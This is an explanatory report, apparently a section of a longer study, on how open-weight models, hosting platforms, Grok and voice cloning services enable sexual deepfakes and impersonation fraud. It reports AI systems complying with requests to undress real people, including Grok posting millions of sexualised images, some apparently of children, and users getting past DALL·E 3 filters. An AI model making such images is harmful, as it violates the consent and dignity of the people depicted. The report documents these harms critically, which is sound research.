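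### From the model to the nudify app

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain that runs from developer to platform to hobbyist to app maker. The developer spends by far the most money. Hobbyists upload their variants to the platforms that host the original model, where others combine and improve them. Each step makes misuse easier for someone with less technical skill than the person before, and most of the people involved never see a victim.

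Hawkins and colleagues counted the model variants on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models of identifiable people. Between the platform's launch in November 2022 and December 2024, uploaders posted 34,439 of these variants, which were downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted a woman. More than 1,000 of all the variants had tags connecting the person to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there, so the "Celebrity" tag was not used only for famous people.

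A fairly small group uploaded most of the variants. Of the 2,804 uploaders, about half had posted only one variant, while one had posted 975. Civitai lets users tip each other in a site currency, and all the variants together had received the equivalent of only about $1,500. Fines or lost income would not put much pressure on people who do this for free, but a platform could ban the most active of them fairly easily.

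The researchers then hand-labelled a sample of 15,349 fairly popular variants from Civitai and Hugging Face. All were based on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, an open-weight image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. About 2,000 depicted real people, 96% of them women.

| Base model | Variants in the sample | Variants depicting real people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) |
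| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) |

By December 2024, less than five months after Flux's release, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted a real person. The hobbyists making them had already had access to Stable Diffusion for two years when Flux arrived, so having an older model did not make a better one irrelevant to them. Uploads of celebrity variants also jumped in the month of Flux's release, which suggests the same thing, although Civitai was growing quickly at the time.

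These figures count tools, and the researchers generated no images with them. One download might lead to thousands of pictures or none, and any pictures might be harmless. The count also leaves out variants that people share privately and everything they make by inpainting. It is good evidence of how easily anyone could get a model of a particular woman, but not of how many sexual images exist.

Civitai's rules help explain why so many variants stayed up. They prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people on the site, but not models capable of making them. An uploader could therefore post an adapter of an actress with a non-sexual sample picture, and anyone who downloaded it could make sexual ones. Civitai enforced its rules against CSAM more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built to produce CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants that made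 photorealistic pictures of minors. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that dozens of models on the site were explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

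Most people without technical skills who make sexual deepfakes use nudify apps, some of which charge only a few cents for a picture. ClothOff is one of the best known, because boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used it in 2023 to make fake nudes of girls they knew. The weakest part of the case against the model developers is that researchers can seldom trace a particular picture to a particular release, because these apps rarely disclose which model they run.

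The apps are easy to find. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found them through simple searches on Google and Bing and across social media. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that openly advertise undressing people, but ordinary photo apps can do some of the same things. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) audited face-swapping apps and found most of them unsafe.

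Some websites supply the photographs as well. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked*, searched for all 5,872 sitting members of the national parliaments in the European Union. Some results were pages with a politician's biography and ordinary photographs, linked directly to nudify apps, so that a visitor could make a fake nude in a few clicks. The apps need only an official portrait, which is part of a politician's job. The study found 138 women and nine men who appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. The gap stayed about as wide after adjustments for age, prominence, political leaning and other differences.

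### Video generators in 2025

By 2025, open-weight video generators had become good enough for people to make sexual deepfakes with them, as they had with image models. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who had seen sexual videos made from an ordinary photograph and thought anyone could now turn an Instagram picture into a fairly realistic clip in ten minutes.

To find out which models people were using, the researchers listed every general-purpose video generator on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, as of 8 October 2025. There were ten model families, counting all versions and derivatives of one developer's model as one family. The researchers then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for places where they could count mentions, but most did not show search totals. They chose three ordinary Reddit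 forums about AI images and video, three sexual ones, Civitai, and a site that archives material from Civitai to get around its moderation.

For each place, they divided a family's share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary results. A figure above 1 means the family is more popular for sexual content than its general popularity would predict. They name four families as used disproportionately for sexual content. The table gives each one's share of the ordinary results, then its share of the sexual results.

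| Model family | Mentions on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 16%, then 40% | 41%, then 62% | 91%, then 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24%, then 46% | 9%, then 8% | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 9%, then 6% | 24%, then 16% | 3%, then 5% |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 11%, then 0.5% | 3%, then 6% | 6%, then 1% |

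Only Wan 2.x has a sexual share larger than its ordinary share on all three measures. The other three models exceed their ordinary share on just one measure each, and LTX-Video is almost absent from the sexual forums on Reddit, so the evidence against those three is thin.

Even for Wan 2.x, the excess in sexual content varies by platform. On Reddit, its share of sexual content is two and a half times its share of ordinary content, while among Civitai's videos the two shares are almost equal. But Wan already accounts for 91% of the ordinary videos on Civitai, so the ratio there could not exceed 1.1. It is more informative to compare the other families, which together made 9% of the ordinary videos and 6% of the sexual ones. This suggests a mild preference for Wan for making sexual videos.

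The plain share is enough to show that Wan 2.x is the open model behind most sexual videos on Civitai, at 94%, and its popularity for landscapes doesn't change that. The ratio matters for the claim that something about Wan in particular, such as weak safeguards, attracts sexual use, and only the Reddit figures and the model counts support that claim. The counts are rough because the researchers found sexual videos on Civitai by searching for three words, and two of the family names, "Wan" and "Cosmos", are ordinary words that can turn up in unrelated posts.

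### What the developers reported

Kamachee and colleagues also read the technical reports for the ten families, looked at the licences, and wrote to all the developers. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied. The table below includes their reply and what the other developers had published.

| Safeguard | Families out of ten with any mention | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual images from training data | 2 | One sentence for Wan 2.x; CogVideoX only by email |
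| Fine-tuning, unlearning or protection against tampering | 0 | |
| Tests for sexual output | 2 | At least a paragraph for Cosmos; CogVideoX only by email |
| Staged release | 0 | |
| A ban on NCII in the licence | 5 | From one sentence to two sections |

The most common protection was a licence clause, which a developer can add with almost no effort but can hardly ever enforce. Stable Diffusion had used the same protection, among others, three years earlier, in 2022.

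If a developer doesn't mention filtering its data, that is weak evidence that it did none, because developers can filter without reporting it and the researchers read only reports in English, though some of the companies are Chinese. Alibaba wrote that it had filtered inappropriate content from all of Wan's training data, but it gave no details and did not answer when the researchers asked for them. Given how people use Wan, either the filter was too loose or users could too easily undo its effect by fine-tuning, and outsiders cannot determine which.

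How much a developer reported about safeguards also doesn't predict how people used its model. Stable Video Diffusion had one of the most detailed licences, but its share on the sexual forums was nearly twice its ordinary share. Mochi 1 had no reported safeguards, and its sexual share was about a twentieth of its ordinary share on both available measures. Some models are probably worse at generating realistic bodies or harder to run at home, and ten model families are too few to separate these causes. Comparing successive versions of one developer's model works better. The main example is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which attracted very little sexual use.

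This material contains little evidence of why the video developers left out safeguards. The four companies in the first table were competing with each other and with hosted services from OpenAI and Google. But a technical report might omit any discussion of safeguards either because the company was under pressure to launch or because it had never considered the problem.

### Hugging Face in 2026

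Besides downloads, Hugging Face offers "Spaces", small demonstrations that run a model in the browser. They are usually free, and visitors need neither a graphics card nor any software. There were about 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, when Bouchaud and Semenzin published *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an investigation for the European research group AI Forensics.

On 25 June, they first collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit content, mostly with the classifier that came with Stable Diffusion, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

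Next they tested the models behind Hugging Face's nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single, undisguised request to make the person topless. Seven of the nine made the edit.

Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests for a week. Visitors always got an error message, so the experiment produced no images. The researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, used a second AI model to sort them, and checked a portion by hand. They found that 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. About six in ten of all requests were therefore attempts to sexualise somebody in a picture. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests, which fits the move from celebrities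 to private individuals, although the researchers could not tell how many of the other pictures showed real people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call their 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but it could also be too high. They counted requests because they chose not to record anything that could identify a visitor, so someone who reworded a request after every error message would be counted many times. The figure also probably doesn't apply to image editing in general, because people whom other tools have refused have fewer alternatives than people who want to remove the background from a photograph. It is still alarming for a free service on one of the main platforms for AI research.

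The investigation also suggests that hosting companies can still stop some misuse of open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model can remove any filter, but a Space runs on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, so the company could put a filter in front of it at any time. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the project page for the investigation, describes a prototype from August that automatically found Spaces capable of making sexual deepfakes. Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the investigation's findings to the European Commission and two French authorities.

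### Sexual content as a proxy for non-consensual content

The video measurements count all sexual content, including consensual material and depictions of people who do not exist. Kamachee and colleagues used this broader category as a stand-in for NCII because searching for NCII raises legal and ethical problems, and because people who make it tend to hide it. They acknowledge that some sexual AI video is in a cartoon style, but saw no sign that any of their ten families was used disproportionately to make it.

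The other two studies allow a rough check. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 257 of the 619 variants whose names advertised sexual content (about 42%) depicted an identifiable person. In most cases that person had appeared in pornography, which is not consent to a synthetic version. On Hugging Face, 83% of the sexual requests targeted a person in an uploaded picture, though image editors need a picture to start from. The two percentages are far apart and neither comes from video, so they are not a sound basis for converting a count of sexual videos into a count of victims.

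Variants without sexual names can also be used to make NCII. Only about 12% of the variants depicting real people had sexual names, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders hid the purpose of others to stay within the platforms' rules. An innocuously named adapter that reproduces an actress's likeness can be combined with a separate adapter for sexual poses to produce NCII, even if neither file looks like a tool for it.

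The proxy is more reliable for comparing models if the non-consensual share is about the same for each. That is doubtful when one model can animate a photograph and another works only from text, because the first is much more useful to someone targeting a particular person. The counts are therefore good evidence that Wan 2.x was the leading open model for sexual video in late 2025, but weaker evidence that it was the leading model for sexual video of real people.

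## Hosted image and video services that relaxed their limits

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted millions of sexualised pictures on X, the social network xAI owned, in under two weeks around New Year 2026. Unlike the developers of open-weight video generators, xAI could have blocked this misuse because it hosted Grok itself.

### Why a company might not block misuse

If most services refuse a request, the few that accept it get nearly all the people who want to make it. Two former xAI employees told the technology publication The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult content, according to Herald Business. Gruber (2026) quotes the estimate as "well over half". The estimate covered pornographic pictures and videos as well as role-play chats, and some people sent their requests to Grok's coding model because it cost less. The figure is two people's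 guess, but a company that believed it would hesitate to add a strict filter.

Much of this content need not involve a real person, so a company could allow nudes of invented people and still refuse to sexualise photographs of real ones. After the scandal, Musk said that Grok's adult setting in the United States allowed upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans", according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. But filters can't detect consent, so a company that wants to protect people reliably also has to refuse many harmless edits, such as a woman trying a swimsuit on a picture of herself. Editing photographs of real people is a main use of image editors, so these refusals make them less useful.

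Grok's pictures also advertised the service. ChatGPT shows a picture only to the person who asked for it, but on X a user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the companies, describes public posting as the default. Everyone who scrolled past saw that the request had worked and how it was worded. The woman in the photograph and her followers could also see the altered picture, and their angry replies added to X's traffic.

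A company that hosts its model may also be tempted to launch with few filters, gain users, and add safeguards only after people complain. Any penalty may come much later. Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's images in November 2026, more than ten months after their number peaked.

### Earlier cases, from Microsoft to Sora 2

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views. 404 Media traced some of them to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, a free image generator that ran OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Midjourney and Meta already offered competing generators. Microsoft's rules banned such images, but the group's members had found ways around its filters. The company strengthened the filters after the reports. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, said he had found a way past DALL·E 3's protections in December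 2023 and had reported it. If so, Microsoft was slow to fix a weak safeguard but had not chosen to relax it.

xAI's first image generator, by contrast, was permissive by design. It arrived with Grok-2 in August 2024, ran on Flux, and readily drew politicians and film stars in embarrassing scenes. DALL·E 3 refused to draw public figures by name, and Google had stopped its Gemini chatbot from drawing people at all that February, after it produced historically absurd pictures. Musk's justification was mostly that Grok was fun.

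OpenAI loosened its rules on 25 March 2025, when it added GPT-4o's new image generator to ChatGPT. Google had released a similar feature to developers two weeks earlier. ChatGPT would now draw adult public figures unless they asked OpenAI to exclude them. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, said that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals towards preventing real harm, and that it did not want to judge who was important enough to deserve protection. Sexual deepfakes remained forbidden. Within a week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million new users in one hour. This happened during a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, so the looser rules on public figures probably contributed little.

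OpenAI released the Sora 2 video app on 30 September 2025, four months after Google released Veo 3 and five days after Meta opened Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos. OpenAI required a living person's permission before users could put that person in a video. It set no such condition for historical figures, and it let users include characters from films and games unless the owners objected.

Most of these looser rules lasted less than three weeks. On 3 October, Altman promised copyright owners a system closer to opt-in. On 16 October, after users had made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI stopped depictions of him at his estate's request and let representatives of recently deceased people ask for the same. It defended the original rule, citing free speech interests in depicting historical figures. A few days later, it promised stronger protection for living performers because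 unauthorised videos of the actor Bryan Cranston had appeared despite the rule requiring permission.

In both of OpenAI's cases, a competitor had just launched something similar, but OpenAI said its reasons concerned users' freedom. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told Siddiqui and colleagues that he thinks companies are loosening their limits on realistic images of real people for commercial reasons, to show that their user bases are growing and that people will pay. This is an informed outsider's opinion, and it fits xAI better than OpenAI, which kept its ban on sexual images of real people throughout.

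### What xAI decided in 2025

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with companies that had started years earlier, and for a long time Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. They found that xAI loosened its rules on sexual content in 2025 as Musk pressed for more users.

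A few weeks before Musk left his government post that May, xAI asked the staff who helped shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual, violent and otherwise disturbing material. Musk was then constantly at the office and sometimes slept there. In meeting after meeting, he promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

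xAI had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 the company had dropped this rule. One person who worked on the image generator could now label AI-generated nudes. This employee had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Another worker said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers that year, and 12 described encountering explicit material, including requests for AI-generated CSAM, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025).

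The company also used sexual content to keep people talking. Weeks after Musk's return, it released Ani, an anime-style companion instructed to be possessive of the user and "always a little horny". The company instructed another companion to ask a fun question if the conversation stalled.

Two of the Post's sources said that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people in similar jobs. Herald Business, citing The Information, puts the team at about six late in the year. Both figures could be right if xAI hired in the autumn. The team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size is only a rough guide to the effort xAI put into controlling sexual images. A small group of senior leaders held much of the remaining responsibility for safety. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving,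 just before X launched its editing feature.

Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and they had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's usual method of detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would also miss newly generated images, because it compared pictures with a database of known illegal ones. The problem was public by June 2025, when a post about Grok digitally undressing women drew more than 27 million views.

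Later lawsuits make similar claims. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). New Mexico accuses the companies of ignoring years of warnings (Vikram, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026).

Former employees may hold grudges, and different reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. Still, the Post had copies of the waiver and the companions' instructions, so its account does not depend on memory alone. Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions.

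### From "spicy" videos to one-click editing

xAI launched Grok Imagine, a tool for making pictures and short videos, on 4 August 2025. When turning a picture into a video, users could choose from four settings, one of which was "Spicy". The next day Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, got topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first attempt without asking for nudity. Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, she noted, had safeguards against both nudity and celebrity deepfakes. xAI at first limited Grok Imagine to paying users, then made it free for everyone on 7 August.

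Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a letter from 15 organisations, quoted Weatherbed's test and criticised the age check. On phones, Grok asked for the user's year of birth with 2000 already selected, so users could pass as adults without changing it. On 11 August, xAI still did not allow the "Spicy" setting on photographs that users uploaded. The organisations warned that xAI could remove this limit at any time, and that doing so would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

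On 29 December X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. A user could press a button on somebody else's post or tag Grok in a reply. The feature differed from the "Spicy" video setting but removed much the same barrier. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, contrasts it with the August app, which was separate from X and made using real photographs harder. With the new feature, users could make a public fake of anyone whose picture was on X.

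Musk joined in on 31 December, sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), gives these figures and dates the surge to Musk's post. But the new feature was only two days old, and users were already copying each other's requests, so it is unclear how much of the increase his post caused.

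As criticism grew, Musk wrote about "heavy usage growth" and boasted that Grok was reaching first place in the App Store in one country after another. Data from the market research firm Sensor Tower gave his claims some support, showing that average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. On 6 January X's head of product reported the highest engagement in the site's history, but did not mention the images. Some people may have come out of curiosity and soon left, and downloads also include people who wanted Grok for something else. Still, the figures suggest that the scandal did not immediately drive users away, even though X limited the public image tool to paying users on 8 January.

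Musk blamed any illegal output on "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts. In November 2026 Grok's developer, by then part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, said that offenders had deliberately broken its terms and worked aggressively to get around its safeguards. It added that it screens every request and finished picture (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

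Many of the requests that worked in January were as simple as asking Grok to put a woman in a bikini, though some users did look for ways around the limits. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawsuit also cites Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor.

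### Counting Grok's images

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate both estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. The Center is a British non-profit that Musk had sued in 2023 over earlier research on X.

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January (9 days) | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) |
| Images Grok posted on X | 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
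| Images classified | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. The center also used AI to help classify its sample. It counted a picture as sexualised if the person was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or appeared to have sexual fluid on them. In the sample, 12,995 pictures met this definition, and 101 of them appeared to show children. Scaling up from the sample gives estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised pictures, including 23,338 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI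 chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

The two extra days explain little of the gap between the estimates. Grok posted only about 200,000 more images in the longer period, of which about 130,000 would be sexual at the center's rate. The totals differ by 1.2 million, so most of the gap must come from what each organisation counted. The Times left out pictures containing only men and aimed for a conservative estimate. It also used a general tool for detecting sexual content, which may not flag an ordinary bikini picture that the center would count.

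With a sample of 20,000, sampling error is unlikely to put the 65% figure off by even one percentage point. It matters more for the estimate about children, which is based on only 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for that total. Judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty, and not every picture of a child in swimwear would meet a legal definition of CSAM.

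A larger problem is that the center classified finished pictures without examining the requests that produced them, so it could not tell whether a picture began as a photograph of a real person or whether that person had agreed. Its total of 3 million may include pictures of invented people and pictures that users altered of themselves. The Times also classified pictures, although Conger and colleagues found that the women in them included well-known influencers, actresses and people who appeared to be everyday users of X. Neither total measures the number of non-consensual images, which was probably very large.

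The City of Baltimore's lawsuit cites an analysis, reported by Bloomberg on 7 January, that found about 6,700 sexualised or undressing images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. The Times estimate averaged 200,000 a day and the center's averaged 273,000. The analysis also found that 85% of Grok's output was sexual. That implies a total of fewer than 8,000 images an hour, but the Times counted more than 20,000 on average, so the analysis may have covered only part of what Grok posted. The 85% share is therefore much less certain than the order of magnitude of the number of sexualised images.

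All these figures also leave out what people made privately in Grok's app and on its website, where Wired found far more explicit material. SpaceX disclosed that xAI's models generated 10 billion images a month in early 2026, according to Herald Business. At that rate, the 4.6 million public pictures were about one in 800 of the images made in those 11 days. The 65% is not a reliable estimate for the rest, because people ask for different things in public and in private.

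Conger and colleagues compare the flood with MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025. At its most popular, in 2023, the site hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. The comparison exaggerates the difference in harm, since a pornographic video is usually worse than a bikini picture, but it shows how many more people could make and see such images once the tool was part of a large social network.

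Reports to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for suspected child exploitation, also rose. X and xAI together filed 116,850 in December and 220,234 in January, according to Oregon's complaint, which Silverman summarises. The companies file these reports themselves, so better detection or public pressure could account for some of the rise. The totals also cover everything on X, not only Grok's images.

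### How far competition explains Grok

xAI's standards fell far below those of its main competitors. David Thiel, former technology chief of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-altering service. A company that drops its safeguards to match a rival ends up with roughly the rival's standards, so xAI looks more like the start-up in the two-firm example, which wins the customers the established company turns away.

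Virginia's lawsuit makes a similar argument, calling Grok a "lagging product" that xAI pushed to tens of millions of new users by removing standard safeguards. Oregon alleges that the company used the "Spicy" mode to distinguish Grok from its competitors. As Rankin points out, both lawsuits draw heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence of the company's motives.

Musk's own opinions are the main alternative explanation for Grok's loose limits, which he might have kept even if Grok had no competitors. From the outset, xAI advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other systems rejected, and Musk has described competing chatbots as "woke". A former employee said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

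But such views don't easily explain why xAI once told its staff to skip sexual material. The company reversed that rule while Musk was pressing for popularity, which suggests the desire for more users mattered. The same article in The Decoder mentions frustration over Grok's failure to catch up. However, Musk had just returned to the office, and his presence alone could have moved the rules closer to his opinions. Siddiqui and colleagues report no message in which a manager argued for sexual images because a rival was ahead. Competition for users probably strengthened a preference Musk already had, and the small safety team left fewer people to object.

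The "Spicy" mode also remained available after the scandal. SpaceX named it as a business risk in its 2026 filing for a share offering, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Companies have to disclose such risks, so this was not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does mean that SpaceX knew the mode could be expensive and still thought it worth offering.

People misused stricter services too. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that 35 state attorneys general acknowledged this when they wrote that Grok "merits special attention". The stricter services had not followed Grok into the same market by early 2026, when the Post still described strict limits at the largest AI companies. Those companies had established products to protect, and apparently Grok's extra downloads did not persuade them to take the same risk.

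## Voice cloning tools and impersonation fraud

xAI is much stricter about voices than it was about photographs. To clone a voice with its tool, a customer has to read a phrase aloud and record about a minute of speech, and the company checks that both recordings come from the same person, according to xAI's *Custom Voices*. Several other sellers only ask customers to tick a box, and Microsoft once published a cloning model that anyone could download and run with no check at all.

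### How a model copies a voice

Developers train a text-to-speech model on recordings paired with transcripts. The model learns which sounds a speaker would probably make when reading a given text, allowing for different voices, accents and ways of speaking. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains how one such model, Voice Engine, copies a particular person's voice. The user supplies 15 seconds of that person's speech, its transcript and a new text. The model starts with random noise and gradually removes it until the result sounds like the person reading the new text.

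A voice cloning model can copy a new speaker's voice without further training, whereas users of early image generators had to train the model further to depict anyone who wasn't famous. If a private individual has posted a short video of themselves talking, that is enough to clone their voice.

Some newer systems treat sound much as a language model treats text. In Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, an acoustic tokenizer compresses 24,000 sound measurements a second into 7.5 units a second. Ninety minutes of speech takes up 40,500 units, which fits within the VibeVoice family's largest context length of about 64,000. The tokenizer also turns a sample of someone's voice into a form the model can imitate, so users without it can't give the model a new voice.

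Software can also change a caller's voice into someone else's during a live conversation. The security company NCC Group found in September 2025 that people with little money or technical skill could do this. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan cited that finding in letters to the voice cloning companies ElevenLabs and Lovo (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

### What the checks can and cannot stop

The weakest proof of consent is a tick-box where customers declare that they have the right to use a voice. Microsoft's hosted cloning service requires a recording of the speaker agreeing to the copy. OpenAI requires the speaker to read a fixed sentence, and rejects the recording if the wording differs from the script or the voice doesn't match the sample.

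Voice-matching software turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the speaker, then compares the lists. A very good clone would produce similar numbers, so matching alone can't prove that a living person is present. OpenAI has urged banks to stop using voices as passwords for much the same reason. xAI transcribes the phrase it asks customers to read while they are reading it, which makes cheating harder, and says that nobody can clone an existing recording. But in its instructions for enterprise customers, updated in October 2026, xAI describes creating a voice by uploading a file and doesn't list a consent recording among the requirements, so the check may not cover those customers.

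Strict consent checks also rule out some of the technology's best uses. During OpenAI's early trials, doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for a school project. She might not have been able to read a consent sentence aloud. xAI advertises its tool for people who can no longer speak, but they would be unlikely to pass its consent check.

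Identity and payment checks deter casual abusers and give investigators a name to start from, unless the customer used someone else's. Some companies also block "no-go voices" by comparing each new clone with the voices of a list of prominent people, which can protect those people but not private individuals. Outsiders don't know how well the blocking works even for people on the list, and Hassan had to ask ElevenLabs how many attempts it had detected and what share it had stopped.

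A watermark can help trace a recording afterwards, but a spoken announcement that the voice is artificial is more useful to the person on the phone, provided the caller hasn't removed it.

None of the consent checks apply to invented voices, which don't copy a real person. Hassan described scammers using AI-generated voices to pose as staff of banks and government agencies, or as a romantic partner met online. ElevenLabs offered ready-made "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices". OpenAI lets all its API customers create a voice from a written description without a consent recording, though its rules forbid imitating a real person. To stop scams that use invented voices, a company has to monitor what its customers make the voices say, or know who its customers are.

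### ElevenLabs opens, OpenAI holds back

ElevenLabs was a new company with $2 million in early funding when it opened its cloning tool to the public in January 2023. By the end of the month, users of the web forum 4chan were posting clips in familiar voices, including one that sounded like the actress Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, found a link to ElevenLabs in one of the posts. The next day the company acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases.

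ElevenLabs said it could trace any recording to the user who made it, and that it was considering requiring payment details or full identification, or approving every clone by hand. On 1 February it announced that free users could no longer create custom voices, that it would ban accounts reported for harmful content, and that it would release a tool for detecting AI-generated audio, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). Restricting cloning to paying users was the cheapest option it had considered, because it brings in money, while checking identities or approving each clone requires staff.

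Two larger companies had similar technology at the time. That January, Microsoft described VALL-E, a model that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample, but did not release it. OpenAI had built its own model, Voice Engine, in late 2022. It used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023 and in a product for developers that November, but only with voices recorded by professional actors. It did not release the ability to copy new voices.

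OpenAI gave a few partners access to its voice cloning tool late in 2023 and announced this the following March in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used the tool. It said it was especially concerned about the risks in an election year and had not decided whether to release the tool widely.

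Voice Engine has since disappeared as a separate product. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI seemed to have replaced it with the audio features of GPT-4o, which at first offered only preset voices. Cloning later returned under the name Custom Voices. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access for customers OpenAI considers eligible. They still have to go through its sales team, and each organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings. OpenAI now sells the voice cloning it previewed in 2024, but in the meantime people it turned away could use ElevenLabs.

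### Microsoft releases VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech model with far fewer restrictions. It could produce a conversation of up to 90 minutes between four speakers, each imitating a voice sample that the user supplied. Microsoft released it under the MIT licence, which lets people copy and alter software almost as they please. In the accompanying notes, Microsoft acknowledged that people could use the model for impersonation and fraud and asked them to use it lawfully.

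Eleven days later, Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the text-to-speech code, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). In a copy of the documentation, GitHub's *VibeVoice TTS*, the instructions for using the model have been replaced with "Disabled due to widespread misuse". Neither source describes the misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether it involved fraud or offensive jokes.

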